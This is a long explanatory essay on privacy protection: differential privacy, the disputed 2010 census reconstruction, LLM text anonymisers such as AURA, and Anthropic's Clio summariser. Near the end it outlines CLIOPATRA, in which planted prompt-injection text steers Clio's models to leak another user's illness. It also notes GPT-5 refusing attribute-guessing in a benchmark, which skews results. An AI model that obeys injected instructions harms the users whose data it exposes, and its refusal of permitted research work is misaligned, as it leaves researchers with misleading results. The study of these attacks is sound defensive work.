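If a curator makes several releases from the same data, their ε values add up, a rule called composition. Suppose the hospital answered the same question 100 times at ε = 1, with fresh noise each time. An attacker could average the answers and bring the typical error down to about 0.14, which is small enough to recover the true count by rounding. Under composition, the 100 answers have a combined ε of 100, which is too high to protect anyone. Curators therefore fix a total ε in advance, often called a privacy budget,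 and stop answering when they reach it.

With a small δ, the total privacy loss from many small releases grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of their number. A curator can then answer about n questions with noise of around √n on each, which is close to the minimum needed to prevent Dinur and Nissim's attack.

Once the curator has made a release, nothing anyone does to it can weaken the guarantee without going back to the raw data. This is called the post-processing property. Suppose an attacker runs a program on the release and the program names a patient. Some set of possible releases would lead the program to name that patient, and the definition already limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any set of releases.

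Even if the attacker's program is a language model that nobody has built yet, with a search engine and unlimited time, the release cannot shift that model's odds by more than the bound. The Anthropic interviews have no such protection. A future model may learn more about a patient from other sources and so start with better odds, but the hospital's release could not multiply them by more than that bound. The same reasoning applies when the release is itself a language model. If developers add enough noise during training, everything the finished model writes is post-processing, so the bound also limits what its output reveals about the training data.

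### What a value of ε allows

When a release has δ = 0, it follows from Bayes' rule that ε limits how much the release can change an attacker's beliefs. For any two possible values of one person's record, such as diabetic and not diabetic, the attacker's odds between them after seeing the release are at most e^ε times the odds before.

An attacker who thinks there is a 1% chance that Eli has diabetes has odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1, these odds can rise as high as 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. At ε = 10, they can rise as high as 22,026 to 99, a probability of more than 99.5%.

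| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 17% | 95% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | over 99.5% | over 99.99% |

These are upper limits, and a release with a proven ε of 10 may reveal very little in practice. But the proof is no reason to expect that, so a curator who relies on a large ε needs other evidence that people are safe. The proof also applies only if the software adds the noise correctly, which someone has to test.

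"Differentially private" therefore means little without a value for ε. Two hospitals could both use the term truthfully even if one limited an attacker to 2.7% confidence and the other allowed near certainty.

### Three hard cases

A medical study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and an insurer raises the premium of a man whom everyone knows to be a smoker. He is worse off because of the study, and the insurer has learned something about his health. But the insurer would have learned it even if he had refused to take part, because the finding comes from thousands of other people. Differential privacy deliberately allows this, since a study that could not reveal the effects of smoking would be pointless.

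*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example. In 2020, 96.7% of the people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, reported their race as White alone. Anyone can guess a resident's race with 96.7% confidence, whether or not that resident filled in the form. Many people would still object if a company used patterns in other customers' data to infer an illness from their shopping, and differential privacy does not protect them from this.

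Secrets that appear in many records are a more serious problem. If k records change together, the odds can change by a factor of e^(kε). If an archive protects each letter at ε = 0.1, a patient with 100 letters is protected only at ε = 10 overall. The curator can fix this by treating all of a patient's letters as one record and adding more noise, but that does not help if the secret is spread across other people's records. Suppose 100 patients from one village mention the illness of the same neighbour, who may not be a patient. Removing any one patient's letters would hardly change a summary of the archive, so the summary could report the illness and still satisfy the definition.

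Finally, the curator may misuse the raw data. Dwork and colleagues assume that a trusted server holds it, and their proof covers only the output that server releases. A hospital could publish differentially private statistics and still sell the original files.

People who do not trust the curator can add noise before they hand over their answers. In randomised response, an old survey method, each person tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails tosses again to choose between yes and no. Someone with diabetes then says yes three times in four, and someone without it one time in four. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is about 1.1. This method is less accurate than having a trusted curator add the noise. In a survey of 10,000 people, the estimated number of diabetics would typically be off by up to 87, compared with little more than 1 if a trusted curator used Laplace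 noise at the same ε.

A language model that reads unprotected letters is in the curator's position, and so is whoever runs it. Adding noise also works poorly for the letters themselves. With a small ε, the rewritten letter would have to be almost equally likely whichever patient it was about, so it would lose most of what researchers want from it.

### The reconstruction of the 2010 census

The largest test of these ideas has been the US census. The law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential and to publish the detailed counts that states use to draw voting districts. From the 2010 census it published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people. Many describe a single census block, the smallest area the Bureau uses, which may have only one resident.

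Before making the tables, the Bureau swapped some households' records between locations. It considered the swapped file too revealing to publish. When it released individual records, it included only a 10% sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it published tables from the same file for every block, because it assumed that combining people's records into totals protected them enough.

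Abowd and colleagues tested that assumption while working for the Bureau as employees and contractors. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, and three tables together reproduced his record. One gave his race as White, another showed that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and the third showed that he was not Hispanic.

In larger blocks, every published count becomes an equation that the missing records must satisfy, and software can search for records that satisfy all of them. Abowd and colleagues used 34 sets of tables. For a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of records fit. To find out how common this was, they calculated how much two solutions could differ in each block. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, there was exactly one solution, and an attacker could establish this from the published tables alone. When the researchers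 left out two of the 34 sets, the number of people in such blocks fell to 83 million, so including those two sets exposed another 14 million people.

The recovered records gave each person's block, sex, race, ethnicity and age, with most adult ages in ranges of a few years. They had no names and came from the swapped file rather than the original answers. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) accepts that reconstruction is not in itself a disclosure.

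Abowd and colleagues put names to the records by matching them to commercial databases of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates from around 2010. Each match gave the attacker a guess at a person's race and ethnicity, which they checked against the confidential census. Of 166 million guesses, 68 million (41%) were correct. When they replaced the commercial data with accurate details from the census, 78% of the guesses were correct.

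### The dispute over chance

The Bureau had been presenting earlier versions of these results since 2019. Abowd, then its chief scientist, called them "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation for using differential privacy*, a 2021 post on a Columbia University statistics blog.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its attack with guessing. In the version they examined, 46.5% of the reconstructed records matched a real person on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. They created 10,000 simulated blocks with realistic sizes and ages, then picked a random age and sex for each. In 52.6% of cases, someone on the block had that age and sex. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity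 would be correct 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46.5%.

They had other evidence that many matches were accidental. The attack did better in large blocks than in small ones, although small blocks ought to be easier to reconstruct. In another of the Bureau's experiments, swapping half of all households reduced the match rate only from 44.6% to 42.7%. Ruggles later added that an investigator would give up after finding that most of the reconstructed data was wrong.

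Abowd and colleagues concede the main point about the national figures, which is that with the commercial data, guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block was right 46% of the time, compared with 41% for the attack. But they dispute how Ruggles and Van Riper counted matches. If a block has one man of 40, the simulation would count ten separate guesses of "man, 40" as ten successes. The Bureau's researchers allowed each real person to match only once. In their later swapping experiment, raising the share of swapped households from 5% to 50% cut the exact match rate from 46.8% to 32.7%, so chance cannot account for all the matches.

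Their more important reply is that the national rate mixes inferences anyone could make from the neighbourhood with those that depend on a person's own census form. In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) argue for comparing the attack with what someone could infer if the person had been left out of the data, which is the comparison differential privacy makes. Someone who guesses from the neighbours will usually be right about people who resemble their neighbours, but almost always wrong about people who do not.

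Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block. They included only people who were the only one of their sex and age group on their block, and only blocks with exactly one solution. The table below shows how often each method was right about them.

| Method | With commercial data | With accurate names, addresses and ages |
|---|---|---|
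| Reconstruction attack | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Guessing the most common answer | 3.3% | 2.5% |

This answers the claim that the attack was no better than chance, at least for the people most likely to suffer from it. With accurate data, the attack made attempts on 2.4 million of them. The commercial result is weaker than it looks because it covers only records that placed the right person in the right block, which were just 37% of the commercial file. A real attacker could not have told which records those were and would have made many more mistakes. The result with accurate data better indicates what a government agency or a large company with good address records could do.

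Ruggles and Van Riper also doubt that anyone would attempt such an attack, because the census covers few topics and much of the information is available elsewhere. *It's None of Their Damn Business* adds that there is no documented case of an outsider using the decennial census to reveal a particular person's answers. Abowd and colleagues reply that race was only an example, and that other tables might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows. They did not carry out those attacks, so the size of that risk is unknown.

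### Noise in the 2020 census

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues applied it to the 2010 data and repeated their attack. For the most exposed group, the share of correct inferences fell from about 95% to 22%, close to what guessing in proportion to the block's population would achieve. Swapping half of all households would have lowered it only to 76–78%.

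The formal guarantee was much weaker than this result suggests. For the data about people in the redistricting tables, the Bureau set ε at 17.14, which would allow an attacker's odds to rise by a factor of about 28 million. That allowance covers everything those tables reveal about a person, and an attacker who wants one answer can use only part of it. Even so, the best evidence that the system protected people is empirical and comes from the simulated attack. In *Assessing Statistical Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private, Hierarchical Count Data*, Kazan and Reiter developed methods for estimating the risk from such releases more directly.

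According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), the Bureau raised ε for some data after users complained about accuracy, which also raised the risk of identification. Publishing some figures, such as state populations, without noise increased the risk further. The National Academies also found that the new system had substantially delayed the data, led the Bureau to publish much less of it, and damaged the quality of some of what it did publish. Critics of the policy were therefore right that it had drawbacks, whether or not their argument about chance is correct.

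### The 2026 ban

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, prohibited the method. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bars "noise infusion" from every statistical product of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order names accuracy as a primary objective and makes coarsening, such as rounding or grouping, the preferred form of protection. The agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort. The order took effect immediately, with no opportunity for public comment, as the Georgetown Center for Children and Families notes in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026).

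The ban rules out differential privacy for these products. Without randomness, a given dataset always produces the same release. If changing one person's record changes that release, the old release goes from certain to impossible, and no finite ε allows that. Suppose, for example, that a hospital rounds its counts to the nearest ten, and an attacker knows that 14 patients other than Eli have diabetes. The attacker can then work out whether Eli has it, because the published count will be 20 if he does and 10 if he doesn't.

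Coarser tables can still make reconstruction harder by giving attackers fewer equations to work with, but they also give everyone else less information. Withholding figures has the same drawback. When Abowd and colleagues applied rules from the 1980 census to the 2010 data, the rules suppressed up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables. Even that much suppression would not have been a provable defence, because the rules did not hide the extra figures that let people recover a missing number by subtraction. Johnson and Bowen warn in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the agencies back towards the 1980 standards, which the Bureau had already called insufficient.

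In August the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirmed that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method either. The ban does not affect the published 2020 census figures. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that Bureau officials conceded that month that the rule would make some data impossible to publish. In September the Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the commerce secretary about an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly household survey.

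The Census Bureau plans to publish a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for comments on it. Without a formal guarantee, the Bureau will have to judge the new tables as it judged those from 2010, by trying to reconstruct individual people's records from them.

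## Language models that anonymise text

The second premise of the argument against trust is that a model that can judge which details identify a person can also use such details to identify people. Whether this is true depends largely on how the model finds the details.

The older method, entity masking, needs no such ability. Software searches for listed types of detail, such as names, places, dates and phone numbers, and replaces each one with a label or asterisks. Microsoft's Presidio and Azure tools work this way. They can classify a word as a probable place name without any information about the person who lives there.

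Masking software misses revealing details that are not among the types it is set to remove. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wrote online about walking over to see the "left shark" after their exams. The phrase refers to a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there. The comment doesn't name a place, so the software has nothing to remove.

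Counting the identifying words that a tool removes can overstate how much personal information it protects. If a writer says they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now, a tool that hides only the second statement hasn't hidden the writer's age, because anyone can work it out from the iPhone's release date. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 675 court judgments and synthetic online texts. Even when tools masked over 90% of the identifying words and phrases, the share of personal information that a model could not infer fell as low as 33%.

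### Guessing and rewriting

Staab and colleagues' method, adversarial anonymisation, uses attempts to infer private information from a text to guide how the text is edited. The curator lists the attributes to protect, such as age, occupation and home. One language model tries to infer them from the text and explains its reasoning. A second model, which can be the same one with different instructions, makes the revealing passages vaguer. The first model then tries again on the new version, without seeing the earlier ones. The process ends when the first model can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

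Suppose a patient writes to a clinic, and the clinic wants to hide the patient's occupation, home and family. In this invented example, the loop takes three rounds.

| Round | Text the guesser reads | Its guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I noticed the bruises in regatta week. I'd carried the juniors' oars up to my flat, all fourteen floors, because the lift was broken again. My twins start secondary school soon, so I need to be well. | Coaches junior rowers; lives high in a tower block; has two children aged about 11 |
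| 2 | I noticed the bruises in a busy week. I'd carried some sports equipment up to my flat because the lift was broken. My children change schools soon, so I need to be well. | Works in sport; lives in a block of flats; has school-age children |
| 3 | I noticed the bruises in a busy week, after carrying something heavy up the stairs. I have commitments soon, so I need to be well. | None |

An entity masker would remove almost nothing from the original, which contains no name, place or date. The loop removes the rowing, the tower block and the twins but keeps the heavy load, which a doctor might want to know about. However, the loop protects only the attributes on the list. The clinic did not list the patient's illness, so if the letter had mentioned a rare blood disorder, the final version might still mention it.

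Staab and colleagues tested the method on the comments of 426 Reddit users, with GPT-4 as the attacker. It guessed 87% of the attributes correctly from the original comments, 66% after Azure's masking and 42% after five rounds of the loop. Some of the remaining correct guesses came from stereotypes rather than evidence. For example, the attacker might guess that a writer who discussed lipstick was a woman, even after the loop had removed every direct reference to her sex.

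The guesser's feedback clearly helped. GPT-4 protected the comments less well after five rounds of rewriting without feedback than after two rounds with it. Larger models, which are generally better at guessing attributes, were also better at anonymising.

The loop's advantage over masking is sometimes smaller. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2. On Reddit comments, the attacker was right 41% of the time after Azure's masking and 37% after the loop. On synthetic comments, the figures were 50% and 33%. The loop produced far more readable text, but it changed more of the original wording and scored lower on the paper's overall measure of usefulness.

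### The problem of knowing what to hide

RAT-Bench (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for anonymisation tools, shows how much the loop depends on its list. It combines people's characteristics from US census survey records with invented names and contact details to match. GPT-4.1 then wrote medical conversations, meetings and chatbot sessions, each containing one direct identifier and five quasi-identifiers.

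After each tool had anonymised the texts, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered the direct identifier, or if the quasi-identifiers it recovered gave a better than one-in-five chance of picking the right person out of the US population. The table shows the percentage of people re-identified.

| Tool | Details stated plainly | Details written in unusual ways | Details only implied |
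|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, one instruction | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Loop, complete list | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Loop, a third of the list | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Loop, Presidio's list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

The loop did better than every other tool when it had a complete list of the 15 attributes that might appear. When it had only a random five of them, it did worse than a single instruction to GPT-4.1 and used much more computation. Azure's low figures came partly from deleting harmless text. Most tools made little difference when the text only implied the details.

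How well masking tools work can also depend on the language of the text. In a smaller comparison of plainly stated details, the re-identification rate after Presidio masked the text was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. When GPT-4.1 anonymised the text, the rate was between 24% and 26% in all three languages.

These percentages are useful for comparing tools, but they aren't estimates of the risk to an ordinary patient. Krčo and colleagues chose people whose characteristics almost singled them out. For quasi-identifiers, the score is also based on the assumption, which Barth-Jones criticised in earlier work, that an attacker has records of the whole population to match against.

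A hospital can't list every identifying detail in ten thousand letters in advance, because different details identify different patients. The Netflix curators had the same problem with films. One solution is to first try to identify the person in each text and see which details were used to do it.

### AURA

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* introduces a system called AURA that works this way. The full version has four stages.

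1. **Find the risks.** A search-enabled agent tries to identify the person from the original text. A model then turns the evidence it used into general categories, such as research area or software used, and adds them to a standard list of eight that includes age, occupation and location.
2. **Mask.** Staab and colleagues' loop rewrites the text for up to five rounds, using the longer list. Software compares the result with the original and turns every changed passage into a numbered blank.
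3. **Reconstruct.** A model fills in the blanks in four different ways, trying to keep as much meaning as it safely can. It cannot change the rest of the text.
4. **Select.** Models check each of the four candidates for attributes that an attacker could still infer, details that are still too specific, and lost research content. AURA rejects candidates with too many specific details if it has a better one, then chooses the candidate that reveals least. It considers lost content only to break ties.

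The researchers tested AURA on the 53 Anthropic interviews they had already found to be re-identifiable. Three search-enabled models tried to identify the interviewee from each anonymised version. The table shows how many of the 53 each model identified, and how much useful information the text kept.

| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
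| One detailed instruction | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One short instruction | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard categories (GPT-4.1) | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, with added categories (three versions) | 2–4 | 6–7 | 0–2 | 72.0–76.1% |

To measure utility, the researchers listed facts about each interviewee's background and about how they used AI. They paired every background fact with every fact about AI use, and counted a pair as kept only if a model could recover both from the rewritten text. AURA with added categories kept 96–98% of the facts about AI use, but only 70–75% of the background facts, which are the most likely to identify someone.

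When both used the same underlying model and the eight standard categories, AURA protected people about as well as the earlier loop and kept somewhat more of the useful information. Most of AURA's additional privacy came from the categories that the attack had found.

A detailed instruction to anonymise text can protect people less well than a short one. One detailed instruction asked a model to generalise names, organisations and unusual combinations of facts, but to leave the rest as intact as possible. Attackers identified about twice as many people from the resulting text as they did after a short request to remove sensitive information. The request to preserve text seems to have affected the model's output more than the request to protect people.

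Rewriting can also introduce errors. Human judges thought 13% of AURA's rewritten passages contained something false, compared with 19% for the earlier loop and half for the short instruction, although they checked only 16 passages for each of the other methods. A small error that may not matter in an interview about office work could matter in a medical letter. Staab and colleagues accept that masking may suit patient records better, because the curator can be sure the software only removed or replaced particular words.

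These results support the second premise for details that identify people in combination, since the best protection came from a system that first tried to identify the person. But the model that does this doesn't also have to rewrite the text. In two versions of AURA, a DeepSeek model with web search found the extra categories, and a Qwen model small enough for an organisation to run itself did the rewriting. Wen and Li's small model, trained on records of attacks, is another example of this division.

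Dividing the work this way solves only part of the hospital's problem, because a system still has to attack the original letter, and its search queries may send private details outside the hospital. Without the search, the hospital would have to use the eight standard categories. In the AURA experiment, attackers identified between 3 and 14 of the 53 people with the standard categories, depending on the models, compared with between 0 and 7 with the search.

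### Finding names in clinical letters

Finding names is easier, and a system can do it very well without being able to identify anyone. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) ran 13 detectors, including a rule-based program, specialised neural networks and several language models, on 400 German hospital discharge letters. The system replaced any word that at least one detector flagged as an identifier. It missed only one of 2,800 mentions of a person, but it also flagged about 13% of the words that were not identifiers.

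Maier (2026), in a blog post also called *The Text Beside the Image*, concludes that a large enough group of detectors makes this kind of processing "very safe" for clinical text. The evidence is strong for names but weaker for the letters as a whole. The researchers had inserted invented names into letters that were already de-identified, and names in real letters may be less regular. They also deliberately left dates in place, and 9.5% of the letters still contained identifying information of a type they had tried to replace.

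They then tested whether an attacker could link mentions of the same patient across letters by comparing the surrounding words. The attack did no better than chance on the protected letters, but it had succeeded only 2.7% of the time on the unprotected ones, so its failure is weak evidence that the protection works. None of their attacks used a search engine to look for a patient from the details of the case, as an agent might to find the rowing coach.

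A collection of real company e-mails provided a better test of linkage. Before anonymisation, the attack picked the right person from about 3,700 candidates 72% of the time. Afterwards it succeeded 0.9% of the time, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on examples. When the researchers required two detectors to agree before replacing a word, the number of names left in the e-mails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack succeeded five times as often. The names that the detectors missed were therefore the main weakness.

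The choice of replacement for a name can also affect how easily a model identifies the person. In one experiment, a language model had to choose which of ten people a passage from a public court judgment was about. It was right 34% of the time when the system had replaced the name with a label such as "[PERSON]", but only 11% of the time, close to chance, when the system had used a false name. Maier and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised the original judgments in training, and that a false name interfered with its recall. On the hospital letters, which are not freely available online, the model stayed close to chance with both kinds of replacement.

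### What a low score means

A low re-identification score measures how particular attackers performed with particular search tools on the web at the time. In text anonymised with Presidio, GPT-5.1 identified 26 people and GPT-5.4-mini identified 40, so a curator who tested only with GPT-5.1 would have missed much of the risk. Even a score of zero is limited evidence, since 0 out of 53 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 6.7%.

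The scores seem fairly stable over short periods. The AURA researchers repeated some attacks two or three months later with the same attackers and the same rewritten texts. The results for 17 interviews per attacker changed little more than when they repeated an attack on the same day. This suggests that the original results were not due to chance, but it doesn't show how a better model would perform.

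A hospital could repeat the test every year with the newest models, but it couldn't recall copies of the letters that researchers had already downloaded. Those copies may stay sensitive for the rest of a patient's life, so the hospital needs to consider the strongest attacker likely to appear in that time, which no current test can include.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* recommends treating anonymisation as ongoing risk management. It advises curators to tell people about the remaining risk and to test against several attackers before release.

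A score that counts only patients also leaves out other people in the text. A hospital letter may describe the patient's mother, partner or neighbour. Oh and colleagues found that when a method concentrated on protecting one person in a text, the others remained much more exposed.

### When similar models rewrite and check

The adversarial loop stops when the guesser runs out of guesses, but the text may still be unsafe. Suppose everyone in the patient's town knows which block has the broken lift, but nothing the model has seen records this. The guesser won't flag the lift as a clue, so nothing will prompt the rewriter to remove it. If the hospital then checks the letter with a similar model, that model will probably miss the clue too.

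Some evidence suggests that language models share weaknesses of this kind. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if both were generally accurate, came from the same developer or shared an architecture. Neither finding is about anonymisation, but both suggest that a second model is a less independent check than it appears.

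The AURA results are mildly reassuring on this point. The versions that used DeepSeek and Qwen models faced attacker models from OpenAI and Google, and did about as well as the version built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If AURA mainly hid details from models like its own, attacker models from other developers should have identified more people. But this comparison can't reveal a clue that all the models miss.

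Oh and colleagues similarly found that changing the attacker hardly affected their ranking of anonymisation methods. This could mean the ranking is reliable, or that the attackers detect and miss much the same things.

RAT-Bench is more exposed to the problem, because GPT-4.1 wrote the texts, powered several of the anonymisers and carried out the attack. Krčo and colleagues also tried newer models as attackers, but GPT-5 often refused to guess people's attributes, which makes every anonymiser look safer than it is.

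Curators can reduce the risk by using checks that are likely to fail in different ways, such as Maier and colleagues' mixture of rules, specialised detectors and language models. A person who knows the area could also read a sample of the letters, but this would show private text to someone who may recognise the patients.

### Rewriting text with a formal guarantee

Differential privacy offers a way to rewrite text without guessing what an attacker will notice. Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues (2024), in *DP-MLM*, describe a method that replaces a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position, the software hides the original token and asks a language model to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible replacement. It limits the scores to a fixed range and then picks a token at random, favouring those with higher scores:

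Pr[token v] = e^(u(v)/T) / Σ e^(u(w)/T), where T = 2Δ/ε

Here u(v) is the score of token v, Δ is the width of the permitted range, and the sum covers every token w in the vocabulary. T controls how random the choice is.

If the original text were completely different, each score could change by at most Δ, so the top and bottom of the fraction could each change by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T). Together they could change the probability by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T), which equals e^ε. So if ε is small, seeing one replacement token reveals little about the original text.

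But the ε values of a letter's tokens add up. At ε = 10 per token, a letter of 500 tokens has a total ε of 5,000. Even a total of 10 is too high to protect anyone, so the guarantee for the whole letter is practically meaningless. Meisenbacher and colleagues' software also leaves common words such as "the" unchanged by default, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

Lowering ε soon makes the text unreadable. For example, a vocabulary might have 50,000 tokens, of which one fits perfectly and gets the highest score, while all the others get the lowest. At ε = 10, the right token is 148 times as likely as any other single token, but with 49,999 others, the software picks it only 0.3% of the time. At ε = 50, the software picks it almost every time. Real scores are more spread out, so the change is more gradual, but the curator still has to choose between nearly random words and a very weak privacy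 guarantee.

In tests of their own method, Meisenbacher and colleagues found that rewriting damaged the text. They trained a model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and its accuracy was 96% with the original reviews, 86% with reviews rewritten at ε = 100 and 69% at ε = 10.

Methods that replace text word by word have further problems. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that their output must have as many words as the input, which makes natural rephrasing difficult. *Guiding Text-to-Text Privatization by Syntax* (2023) studied an earlier method that ignores grammar when choosing replacements. As the researchers strengthened the privacy setting, the output became almost entirely nouns.

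Unchanged words can also help an attacker work out the ones that changed. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this by giving a language model a few examples of original text and prompting it to restore a rewritten passage. Such an attack can't break the differential privacy guarantee, but when ε is large, the guarantee still allows much of the original text to be recovered.

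The AURA researchers ran DP-MLM on the same 53 interviews. The table shows how many people each attacker identified at five of the seven settings the researchers tried.

| ε per token | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14.1% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 51.2% |
| 100 | 11 | 13 | 3 | 55.2% |
| 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |

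At ε = 10, nobody could be identified, but the text was useless. One sample contains the phrase "compassion anderson hz vascular extant". At ε = 70 and above, the text kept less useful information than text anonymised by AURA with added categories, and all three attackers identified more people from it. The formal guarantee was no help at those settings. Any protection that remained came from garbled clues, and it could be measured only by running the attacks.

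RAT-Bench found that TEM, another method that adds noise word by word, gave even less protection. With TEM's privacy setting at ε = 11, the attacker could still re-identify 88% of people whose details the text had stated outright.

Differential privacy works better when a curator applies it to a whole collection of documents. Developers can, for example, train a model with added noise and have it write synthetic letters that resemble the originals overall. This method needs many documents and still loses some accuracy, and researchers don't get the patients' actual letters.

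## Language models that summarise private conversations: the dispute over Clio

Researchers don't always need to read private messages themselves. If a model reads a hospital's messages and reports only the common themes, it determines what people will see, as a curator would.

Clio is the best-documented system of this kind. Anthropic built it to study how people use its AI assistant, Claude, and renamed it Anthropic Insights in 2026. People tell Claude about their illnesses, debts and employers, and Clio looks for patterns across these conversations, sometimes a million or more at a time.

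### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how the system turns conversations into short descriptions of what groups of users are doing.

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places, contact details and all proper nouns.
2. Software turns each answer into an embedding and groups answers with similar meanings into clusters.
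3. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads 50 randomly chosen answers from each remaining cluster, along with 50 similar answers from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
5. The same large model, with different instructions, rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. Clio removes those that score too low.

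Suppose a user writes, "I coach the juniors at Millbrook Rowing Club and I've just been diagnosed with aplastic anaemia. Can I fly to our regatta?" The small model might reduce this to "The user asked whether it is safe to fly with a rare blood disorder." An analyst would see only a cluster called something like "Give advice on travelling with a medical condition".

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, as anything that could identify one person or a small group or organisation, such as a village of 100 people. They considered differential privacy and k-anonymity but found them difficult to apply to free-form descriptions. They rely instead on several imperfect layers of protection and on tests of the result.

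These layers limit what most people see, but Anthropic still holds the conversations, and a few authorised employees can open them. Anthropic also runs a separate version of Clio, without the minimum cluster size or the audit, to catch misuse. Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that staff can link this version's results back to individual accounts.

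### Anthropic's own tests

To measure how much private information got through, Tamkin and colleagues used the auditing model to score text from 5,000 conversations at three points in the process. A score of 1 means the text could identify a person or small group, and 2 means it could identify a particular organisation or community. A score of 3 means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, which they treated as acceptable.

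About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. That share fell to about 1.5% after the small model extracted its answers. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

These results depend on how accurately the model scored the descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues checked it on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which they had edited to include fictional private details such as names, addresses and financial information. It classified 98% correctly. That is good evidence that it can recognise the kinds of details they inserted, but weaker evidence that it can recognise combinations of ordinary details, such as an age, a sex and an illness, which most re-identification attacks use. The same model also wrote the descriptions it scored, so it could overlook a detail when writing a description and again when scoring it.

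This test also used only ordinary conversations, in which nobody was trying to make Clio reveal anything. In *Research highlight*, Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, notes that the Clio paper's list of remaining risks leaves out deliberately planted data.

### CLIOPATRA

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested what happens when an attacker plants data. The attacker has conversations with the AI assistant, hoping that Clio will group them with another user's. Some of the text in these conversations acts as instructions to Clio's models, a technique called prompt injection, and steers the description of the group towards what the other user said.

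The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, built from Anthropic's published instructions, rather than Anthropic's live system. They ran the copy on 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public dataset. Their targets were 100 synthetic medical chats, each giving a patient's age, sex, symptoms and an illness from the patient's medical history. The attacker had to work out the illness.

In the main experiment, the attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and had a list of the possible illnesses. The attacker also knew which models the system used and the minimum cluster size, could open a few accounts, and could read the finished descriptions. To see how much anyone could guess without the descriptions, Annamalai and colleagues gave a Claude model the patients' personal details. It named the right illness for 22% of the patients.

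They ran the copy with four families of models. The table shows results for two versions of the attack. In the first, the attacker always guesses, using the Claude model's guess when the descriptions don't help. In the second, the attacker answers only when a description matches the patient and names an illness.

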